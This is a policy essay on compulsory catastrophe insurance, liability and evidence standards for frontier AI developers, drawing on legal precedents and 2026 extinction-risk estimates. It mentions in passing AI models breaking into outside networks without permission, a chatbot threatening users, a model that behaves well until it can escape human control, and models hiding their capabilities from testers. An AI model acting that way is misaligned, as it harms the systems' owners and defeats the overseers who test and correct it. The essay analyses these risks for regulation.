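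Tokson replies that governments have never waited for exact figures before dealing with pandemics or climate change, though he accepts that AI is more uncertain than either. He also rejects the political principle behind the objection, that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He says this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. His appeal to expert opinion is less convincing, because the experts' estimates are not very precise. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, but in a large 2023 survey the median was 5 or 10 per cent depending on how the question was worded.

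Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of extinction risk from AI are not based on past cases or a tested theory, but their conclusion goes too far. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase that risk, and this estimate has the same weakness.

Their positive advice, to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, is more useful. Strict liability largely meets that standard, because a developer that causes no harm pays no damages. Reporting break-ins meets it too, since break-ins do happen. Compulsory catastrophe insurance doesn't meet it, because most of the $1 billion a year would be wasted if the risk were negligible. Its supporters therefore have to argue that the risk is more than negligible.

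### What the developers' own staff believe

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years, an estimate Gary Marcus disputes. Samuel Marks, a colleague, added that senior employees are generally the most concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

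People at other companies were worried too. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was alarmed but did not know what probability to assign to extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

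These people are estimating different risks. Dario Amodei's figure of 25 per cent, in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*. He fears much more capable systems that AI helps to build, so an insurer could not use his 10 per cent estimate to price a policy on a model released this year.

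The figures also change as people repeat them. Pringle reports Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" as a maximum of 10 per cent, and Scott Bessent cited a 10 per cent chance when he refused the laboratories a liability shield. Axios reports that people inside a laboratory can use the same number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 per cent.

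There is some reason to suspect executives of hype, since Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that might value it at $2 trillion, but hype is a poor explanation for Coxon's resignation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. A better reason to treat these people's estimates with caution is that they are not a random sample. People who fear AI are more likely to take safety jobs, and those who agreed with Coxon were probably more likely to reply to him. They also talk to one another, so ten similar estimates are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

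They do know things that outsiders don't, including how unreleased models behave. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling a superintelligent system is better evidence than his percentage, because he is in a position to know whether there is a plan and the admission does his employer no obvious good. Together, the warnings are enough to make the threat realistic in Gardiner's sense, but they are a poor source of numbers for a formula.

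The exact probability of extinction gets more debate than it needs, because even a low estimate can justify spending a lot to reduce the risk. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the forecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 0.005 per cent a year. If each life is valued at $1 million, a $1 billion measure would pay for itself by removing about one four-hundredth of that risk. It is harder to establish whether compulsory insurance would remove any of it, which depends on whether precautions against smaller disasters also work against extinction.

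### Rules made before and after disasters

In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it without testing it for safety, which no law required. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because they were mislabeled, since an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed in 1938, with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it.

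That requirement later prevented a larger disaster. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate, although nobody had yet shown that it harmed unborn children. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, of whom the FDA counted 17 in the United States.

Aviation rules have mostly followed crashes. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration. After a 1974 crash in Virginia, the agency ordered airlines to install alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Flying became very safe this way because each crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage for investigators to study. AI companies can learn from break-ins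 in the same way. But they could learn from a disaster the size of Covid only after millions of people had died, and no one would be left to learn from extinction.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, three months before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station started up and more than two decades before Three Mile Island. A government study that year had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts put the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At those odds, the expected property damage was between $7 and $70,000 per reactor per year. Congress required insurance without settling that disagreement, so the act is a good precedent for requiring it before anyone knows the odds. It is a weak precedent for imposing insurance on companies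 that object, because the nuclear industry wanted the law, which capped companies' liability.

Governments have also acted too late on dangers that scientists already understood fairly well. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to do nothing about tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. They argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more research to delay regulation, and that AI companies could do the same. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but by 1965 researchers had counted many deaths among smokers, and nobody has a similar count for frontier AI.

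After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and kept nearly all of them closed for years, which probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Electricity prices rose and people used less heating. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that this caused about 1,280 deaths from cold in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, or 320 a year. Officials attribute one death to radiation from the accident and roughly 2,300 to the evacuation and its after-effects. If a second accident would have been as deadly, the shutdown had to cut its yearly probability by more than 320/2,300, or about 14 percentage points, to prevent more deaths than it caused. But Japan had had only one such accident in about 45 years of nuclear power, a rate of roughly 2 per cent a year.

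Cases like these cannot show which mistake is more common, because each side chooses the cases that support it. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues examined 88 alleged examples of needless precaution and accepted only four as genuine. Four is probably too low, because one of the colleagues, Joel Tickner, had co-edited a book on how to put the precautionary principle into practice, and scientists were still arguing about many of the risks in the other 84 examples.

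### Delay costs lives too

Cancer kills about 9.7 million people a year. If AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a safety law delays that by three months, about 240,000 people will die who would otherwise have lived. This is the strongest argument against precaution, because it applies even if lives matter more than profits.

The expected-cost test works with lives as well as money. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the three-month delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that catastrophe by more than 24 percentage points, which is hard to believe. If it would kill all 8 billion, a cut of 0.003 percentage points is enough. The delay can therefore be worthwhile for preventing extinction even if it isn't for preventing a large terrorist attack.

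People who die because a treatment came late are also easy to overlook. Nobody can name them, and their families don't know they have anything to complain about. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the heart drug practolol, which British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not, would save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and intestines, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Safer drugs of the same type later proved to save lives after heart attacks, so Wardell was right that delay could cause deaths, though unlucky in his choice of drug.

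Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, answers the argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He agrees that the benefits could be immense but would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's death or the loss of democracy. This is persuasive only if the extra time makes AI safer. If researchers learned nothing about controlling AI during a three-month delay, the same 240,000 lives would be lost with no gain in safety.

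Most financial requirements would not delay cancer treatment by anything like three months. Paying a premium takes no time. An insurer might refuse to cover a new model until it had done more tests, but medical researchers could keep using older models, and a new drug still needs years of trials however quickly AI discovers it. But if a requirement delayed treatment by three months, the delay would matter far more than the premiums. At $1 million a life, 240,000 deaths are a loss of $240 billion, as much as 240 years of premiums at $1 billion a year. A legislature could reduce the risk of delay by letting the insurer charge more for a model it had not finished testing and refuse cover only when a test had found a specific danger.

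## How much proof the law should demand

Courts have required very different amounts of evidence before letting a government restrict something that may be dangerous, depending on what the statute says and whether a legislature or an agency made the rule. An agency has only the powers a statute gives it, so it usually has to show that the facts fit the statute, while a legislature can act on much less evidence.

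### Lead in petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it let engines run more efficiently. Fifty years later, cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. Large amounts of lead are poisonous, but nobody could prove that the lead from petrol had harmed anyone. People also swallow lead in food, some small children eat flakes of old lead paint, and a blood test cannot show where the lead came from.

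The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive that "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency decided that leaded petrol posed a significant risk to people in cities, especially children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in stages over five years. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the agency needed proof of actual harm.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, ruled against the manufacturers by five votes to four. It reasoned that a law about danger lets the agency act before anyone is hurt, just as a hurricane endangers a town even if it later turns away. One manufacturer also argued that the harm must at least be probable. The court answered that danger depends on both the probability and severity of harm, so a small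 chance of a great harm can be enough.

The judges relied partly on a case from the year before, about a mining company that was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, where several towns got their drinking water. The claim that swallowing the waste caused cancer rested mainly on what the court in that case called an "acceptable but unproved medical theory". The court ordered the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was uncertain.

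Congress had required more proof elsewhere in the same act. The EPA had to find that a pollutant did actual harm before it could begin setting national air quality standards for it. Those standards required every state to draw up a plan and meet deadlines, so setting them by mistake would have been expensive.

Some of the best evidence about leaded petrol came after the rule. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent, closely tracking the fall in refiners' use of lead.

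### Benzene in factories

The Supreme Court asked for more proof in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. In one study of 748 workers at two Ohio factories, seven had died of leukaemia, compared with about 1.4 expected deaths. The first report on the study put their exposure at 0 to 15 parts per million, but it had at times been in the hundreds.

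OSHA's policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit that industry could manage. It did not estimate how many workers would fall ill at 10 parts per million.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit, and could not leave industry to prove that a level was safe. Three of them added that the agency had to show that the risk was more likely than not significant. They said this was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA would not have to wait for workers to die. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance might well be. OSHA then estimated the risk and adopted the same limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

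An AI agency working under a similar statute would have trouble meeting this test. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) warns that the demand for numbers may be hard to meet for parts of climate change. AI catastrophes are even harder to quantify. The test is also better suited to dangers that workers face every day than to rare disasters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 Americans. In a population of 340 million, each person would have about a 1-in-750,000 chance of dying in such an attack over 45 years, far below one in a thousand. At the same odds, the attack would have to kill about a million people to raise that risk to 1 in 750.

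### An antibiotic for farm animals

European farmers used to feed healthy animals an antibiotic called virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Hospitals wanted to keep a related drug for patients whom other antibiotics could not cure. Denmark banned the additive first. The EU's own scientific committee advised that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council of the European Union banned it in 1998.

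Pfizer, which made the additive, challenged the ban and lost in 2002. According to *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the case, the Court of First Instance ruled that the authorities did not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk" but could not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They could depart from their committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons.

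Break-ins by AI agents would easily pass this test, because they have happened. A biological attack that a model made possible would probably pass too, since governments can test how well models answer questions about pathogens, even if they cannot test whether anyone would succeed in using the answers. A model that behaves well until it can escape human control is a harder case, because it might leave no evidence to verify.

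### Bonds for hardrock mines

The three cases above concern limits on a substance. The EPA has also had to decide whether to make a whole industry prove that it could pay for harm it caused, a requirement much closer to what some people propose for AI.

The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous waste, with a public fund to cover the cost when they do not. To ensure that companies would have the money, Congress told the EPA to require certain kinds of facility to carry insurance, surety bonds or something similar. The agency was supposed to choose the first industries by 1983, but it did not do so until 2009, after environmental groups had sued. It chose hardrock mining, which includes gold, copper and phosphate mines. The groups went to court again to make the EPA propose a rule, which it did in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. Thirteen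 months later, the EPA decided not to adopt the rule.

Mines had caused pollution, some of it at great public expense. In *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA Section 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* (2018), the EPA argued that this pollution was evidence about old mines, whereas the rule would apply to modern ones. One of the agency's earlier reports had compared 24 badly polluted sites with mines operating in 2009 and found the same hazardous substances at both. In 2018, the agency responded that a substance can be present without putting anyone at risk. Some of the old pollution also came from practices that the law has since restricted. For instance, mills that use cyanide to extract gold may no longer discharge any waste water. Another of the agency's reports noted that many sites had been active for a century or more, which made it hard to tell whether a leak came from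 old or new equipment.

The EPA also cited cost. It estimated that the rule would cost the industry $111 million to $171 million a year and save the government $15 million to $15.5 million a year in cleanups. The estimated cost was 7 to 11 times the saving.

Mines already had to provide other financial guarantees, because the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service require them on federal land and many states have their own rules. Ford (2019), in *Environmental Groups' Push to Impose Additional Financial Assurance Requirements*, reports that both agencies opposed the EPA's plan, as did many states. Insurers and banks told the EPA that few of them would offer the guarantees it wanted. They particularly disliked a part of the statute that let claimants demand payment directly from the guarantor. The EPA also conceded that its formula for the size of each guarantee used information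 irrelevant to the risk from modern mines.

The environmental groups challenged the decision in *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019) and lost. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the D.C. Circuit found the word "risk" in the statute ambiguous and deferred to the EPA's reading of it as financial risk, not risk to health or the environment. The court also held that the statute did not require the EPA to regulate this industry and that the agency's economic analysis was good enough.

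Earthjustice, which represented the losing groups, argues in *Court Allows Trump EPA to Abandon Financial Requirements for Disaster-Prone Mining Industry* that Congress had ordered the EPA to require bonds, and that mining is the country's largest source of toxic pollution according to the EPA's own inventory. The EPA answers that the inventory records the amount of toxic chemicals that companies release, not the amount that reaches people. That is a fair point about health, but a court that had read "risk" to include the environment might have given it less weight.

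The cost comparison is the weakest part of the EPA's case, because it counts only what the government would have saved. It leaves out harm to people and rivers that nobody pays to repair. The EPA did consider whether bonds would make mine operators more careful, but concluded that other laws already gave them enough reason to be careful.

### What the mining decision means for AI

The EPA's best argument for not requiring bonds from mines was that mines already had to provide some. That argument doesn't apply to AI, because no American law makes a frontier developer provide any financial assurance for a catastrophe.

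Its argument about old evidence applies to both sides. If pollution from mines that opened a century ago is weak evidence about modern mines, then years without a catastrophe from weaker AI models are weak evidence about current ones. A lawsuit over a withdrawn chatbot is likewise weak evidence about its replacement.

Compulsory AI insurance would do worse on cost than the mining bonds. At the prices insurers mentioned to Trout, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. If the yearly chance of a full claim were 0.2 per cent, expected claims would be only $4 million a year, and the premium would be 30 to 50 times that. An agency that used the EPA's method would therefore reject the requirement, though one that counted all the harm might not reject it. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected loss at the same risk would be $200 million a year.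 A $120 million premium would then be worth paying if insurance removed at least three-fifths of the risk, but nobody knows whether it would.

The EPA's remaining objections were that few insurers would offer cover and that nobody could calculate the right amount. Both apply at least as strongly to AI.

One part of the ruling is now less secure. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the agency's reading of an ambiguous word, as courts then had to if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An AI agency could not count on a court to accept its reading of "risk", whether narrow or broad.

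In 2020 the EPA also declined to require financial assurance from the chemical, electric power, and petroleum and coal products industries. Forty years after Congress told the agency to act, no industry had to provide it under that part of the law. The reason is partly political, but the statute also made inaction easy by attaching no consequence to it.

Congress avoided this problem in 1984, when it wanted the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste that companies buried. Congress set a series of dates after which companies could not bury untreated waste unless the EPA had issued the standards. The EPA finished the last of them in May 1990, on the final deadline. A law on AI insurance could similarly set an amount of cover that would apply from a fixed date unless the regulator found good reason to change it. Those who wanted less cover would then bear the burden of proof, whereas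 the Superfund law placed it on those who wanted more.

### Congress needs much less

A legislature can impose a financial rule on an industry without proving anything to a court. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants challenged the Price-Anderson Act, which then limited liability for an accident to $560 million. They argued that the figure was arbitrary and could leave victims unpaid. The Supreme Court upheld the limit. It treated the act as an ordinary economic law, which is valid unless challengers show that it is irrational. The justices accepted that any figure would be arbitrary to some extent, because nobody knew how likely an accident was or how much damage it would do.

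That case was about a limit on what companies owe, but the same test applies to a duty to insure and to the choice of which companies to cover. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court ruled that a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". An ordinary insurance requirement for frontier developers would easily pass this test. A law that penalized a model's output might face a stricter test because the Constitution protects speech. A state law could also fail if it interfered too much with business in other states.

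The table arranges the decisions roughly by how much proof each government needed, starting with the least. The last column applies the same standard to compulsory insurance for frontier developers.

| Decision | Who acted | What was enough | Could AI insurance meet the standard now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Duke Power* (1978) | Congress | A rational reason, even without evidence | Yes |
| *Pfizer* (2002) | Council of the European Union | Scientific support for the risk, short of proof | Yes for hacking, probably for biological weapons |
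| *Ethyl* (1976) | EPA | A significant risk of harm, taking severity into account | Probably for hacking |
| Benzene case (1980) | OSHA | A finding of significant risk at the existing limit, which OSHA had not made | Doubtful, because nobody can estimate how often disasters would happen |

*Wheeler* does not belong in the table because the EPA had decided not to require financial assurance. The case shows that an agency can lawfully make that choice even when an industry is proven to have done a lot of harm.

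Since American courts would let Congress act on almost no evidence, legislators have to decide for themselves how much they want.

### The argument over SB 1047

California legislators faced that choice in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test whether their models could cause mass casualties or other very large harm, and be able to shut a model down. Casper and colleagues quote a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

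Seventeen researchers took a more careful position in an article that year. They wanted AI policy to follow scientific understanding, and thought governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Under this approach, governments could still adopt milder measures, such as incident reporting, on weaker evidence.

Lofgren was right about the evidence in 2024. But her objection is a stronger argument against a ban or an expensive bond than against SB 1047, because much of the bill required testing and planning. A legislator who wants evidence before requiring tests may wait a long time, since much of the evidence would come from the tests.

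Casper and colleagues add that the companies control what everyone else can find out. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, released in 2023, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also pay for much AI research and employ many of the researchers. And lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an engineer's worried email can later persuade a jury. A company that never investigates a danger may therefore do better in court than one that investigates and keeps records. To remove that advantage, Casper and colleagues would require every developer to document its risks and let courts compare one developer's documents with another's.

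They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI businesses that the article did not originally disclose. Readers should have known that, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence about who was right. OpenAI and Anthropic were more open than Casper and colleagues might have expected, and published detailed accounts of their own models' behaviour. However, OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its incident, and the first two organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the break-ins. If both companies had kept quiet, opponents of regulation could have kept calling such break-ins hypothetical.

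The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) replies instead that people can sometimes foresee a kind of disaster they have never recorded. It cites Mount St. Helens, where geologists expected an eruption although the volcano had been quiet for more than a century. The example is weaker than it seems, because geologists had dated the ash and mud from many earlier eruptions of the same mountain, and it shook for two months before it exploded in May 1980. The paper argues more convincingly that the government could make developers report what they know even if today's safety tests were worthless.

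### California's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and was one of the 17 researchers. Their final report, published in June 2025, nevertheless concluded that legislators could use simulations, theory and the history of other industries as evidence, not only harm that had already happened. Their draft had said that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

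The comparison makes AI forecasts look more reliable than they are, because physicists could calculate the power of a bomb from a tested theory, and no such theory exists for AI. But it still shows why forecasts shouldn't be ignored altogether. The experts mainly recommended measures that would produce more information, such as public disclosure, incident reporting, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, adopted several of them.

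Weil and Arnold commented on the draft that information is not enough. They pointed out that the science of climate change has been reasonably clear for decades, and that alone did not lead fossil fuel companies to cut emissions. They wanted companies to bear the cost of the risks they create. A carbon tax would do this for climate change, but a tax on AI risk would require someone to measure the risk beforehand. They therefore preferred liability, under which a company pays only for harm that happens.

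### Matching the measure to the evidence

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with AI, such as which models it may release, and a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how a developer works, for instance by making it register its models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they cost little and would help produce the missing evidence.

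Compulsory insurance does not fit this division well. It forbids nothing, so it looks like a process rule, but it could cost a developer as much as $200 million a year. The argument for acting on weak evidence depends on the measure's low cost, so it is better to ask how much a measure would cost if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The table gives this cost for five developers over ten years, using the insurance prices above.

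| Measure | Cost over ten years if there was never any danger | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Some staff time | A believable account of how harm could happen |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | No damages, but some legal fees and perhaps some abandoned products | The same, and a reason to think victims could not prove carelessness |
| $2 billion of cover for each developer | $6 billion to $10 billion in premiums | Tests or incidents showing that current models could cause a particular disaster |
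| $20 billion of cover for each developer | $60 billion to $100 billion in premiums | An estimate of the probability that independent experts would defend |
| Banning a model | Everything the model would have been used for | Strong evidence about that model, though less if it might kill millions |

The premiums are higher than the cost to society, because part of them would be profit for the insurers. They are still much larger than the cost of liability or reporting.

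Weil and Arnold give the main reason to accept liability on weaker evidence, which is that people who disagree about the risk can still agree that a developer should pay if the harm occurs. Rules that cost a lot in advance, by contrast, need wide agreement that the risk is large. A court would also decide after the event, when it would know much more than a legislature could beforehand.

One objection is that liability is meant to affect companies' decisions before any harm occurs. Suppose a laboratory with $10 billion could earn $80 million a year from a new model, but believes there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the model will cause a $100 billion disaster. The laboratory can lose no more than its $10 billion, so it expects to lose $100 million a year in damages and does not release the model. If the true risk was zero, the public has lost a useful product even though nobody sued.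 Developers might also worry that juries would blame them for disasters they did not cause.

This objection shows that liability has drawbacks, but it does not make liability equivalent to insurance. The laboratory gave up the model because of its own estimate of the risk, and it knows more about the model than a legislator does. Weil and Arnold add that the risk of too many lawsuits is lowest when the event that allows a claim is clear and rare, as a catastrophe would be. The risk is higher in medicine, where patients often do badly even when everyone has taken care.

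Liability works through the developer's own beliefs, so it has the least effect on developers who underestimate the danger. It also has less effect on those that could not pay damages. It costs so little partly because it may barely change how a reckless or nearly bankrupt company behaves. Insurance is meant for those companies, so a legislature that chooses liability because it is cheaper cannot expect the same protection.

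A time limit can also reduce the evidence a measure needs. Congress first passed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years and had to reconsider it before extending it. A three-year insurance requirement for five developers would cost at most $3 billion at the prices in the table, and would show what insurers charge and whether they carry out inspections.

### What a casualty threshold does

Several AI laws and bills define a catastrophe by a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. These thresholds look similar but have very different effects.

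| Law or bill | Threshold for casualties | What happens when a case reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | 100 deaths, or 500 people injured or made ill | Victims can recover without proving carelessness |
| SB 3444 | 100 people killed or seriously injured | The developer owes nothing unless it acted intentionally or recklessly |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The developer's safety framework must cover the risk, and it must report the incident if the harm occurs |

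Suppose a careless developer's model causes an accident that kills 99 people and injures nobody else, and courts award $1 million for each death. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe $99 million. If one more person died, it would owe nothing, provided it had qualified for protection and had not been reckless. Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, if a hundredth person died, none of the families would have to prove carelessness. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but SB 3444 would give a developer less reason to prevent the larger accident than the smaller one.

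Thresholds also raise a problem of proof when the deaths occur in separate events, which the ARCH Act counts together over 12 months. Suppose 300 people died by suicide in a year after conversations with a chatbot, and those conversations raised the risk of suicide by half. About 100 of the deaths would be due to the conversations, enough to reach the threshold. But for any one family, the chance that the conversations caused the death would be one in three. A court could be fairly sure that the developer had caused a catastrophe as the act defines it, even though no family could prove its own claim from the statistics.

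The threshold in SB 53 mostly applies before anyone is hurt. A developer has to plan for a foreseeable risk of a catastrophe, and the state can enforce that duty without waiting for 50 casualties. If only actual catastrophes counted, the law would produce almost no information.

Anthropic has reportedly drafted a federal law under which the government's power to ban a model would depend partly on a threshold number of deaths. A ban is useful only before the deaths occur, so somebody has to predict them, and how likely the law requires them to be matters more than the number. The government might be able to ban every capable model if the law covered any that "could" contribute to 100 deaths, but almost none if the deaths had to be more likely than not. The second standard would exclude even a model with a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people. The reasoning in *Ethyl* suggests a better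 rule, under which the government needs less certainty as the number of possible deaths rises.

### Cover that rises with the evidence

A legislature could start with a small insurance requirement and increase it if specified events occur. Early American motoring laws worked a little like this. A 1925 Connecticut law required drivers to prove that they could pay for future accidents only after they had caused one or broken certain traffic rules. The law did nothing for the victims of a driver's first accident. Massachusetts made insurance compulsory for all car owners from 1927, and other states eventually did the same.

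Waiting for the first AI catastrophe would be a much worse mistake than waiting for a driver's first crash, so the law would have to respond to earlier evidence, such as test results and near misses. The table gives a hypothetical schedule, with premiums at 6 to 10 per cent of the cover.

| What has happened | Cover required | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous result in government tests | $200 million | $12 million to $20 million |
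| A model breaks into a realistic, defended network in a government test | $2 billion | $120 million to $200 million |
| A developer's model breaks into an outside system without permission | A further $500 million for three years | A further $30 million to $50 million |

Supporters and opponents of insurance could both accept a schedule like this while still disagreeing about the risk, because someone who expects models to stay harmless would expect the cover to stay at $200 million. But both sides would have to agree on the tests, and small differences in wording would matter. The network that OpenAI's models compromised in December 2026 had realistic defences built into it, but nobody was actively defending it. Whether OpenAI would now need $2 billion of cover depends on how the second row is read.

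The government would have to run the tests, because developers would have a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities. Its testers would need access to models before release and a way to tell whether a model was hiding what it could do.

Developers would be more tempted to hide near misses. On the schedule above, a developer that reported a break-in would pay an extra $90 million to $150 million over three years, while the maximum fine under SB 53 for failing to report is $1 million. If one in five concealed break-ins came to light, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $450 million to $750 million for reporting to be cheaper. A legislature could lower that figure by charging less for incidents that developers reported promptly, much as the aviation reporting system offers leniency to pilots who report their own mistakes.

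Insurers might also raise prices sharply after a near miss, as cyber insurers did after the ransomware attacks, or refuse to sell more cover just when the law required it. The law could give a developer some months to comply, or let it deposit the money while it looked for an insurer.

The law should also allow the requirement to be reduced. Several years without near misses would be a better reason to reduce it than several years without deaths, but only if someone had searched for near misses as thoroughly as Anthropic searched its records in 2026.

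A schedule of this kind cannot respond to a danger that gives no warning, such as a model that behaves well until it can escape human control. A legislature that wanted more cover for that danger would have to set a higher starting amount without waiting for tests or incidents to justify it.
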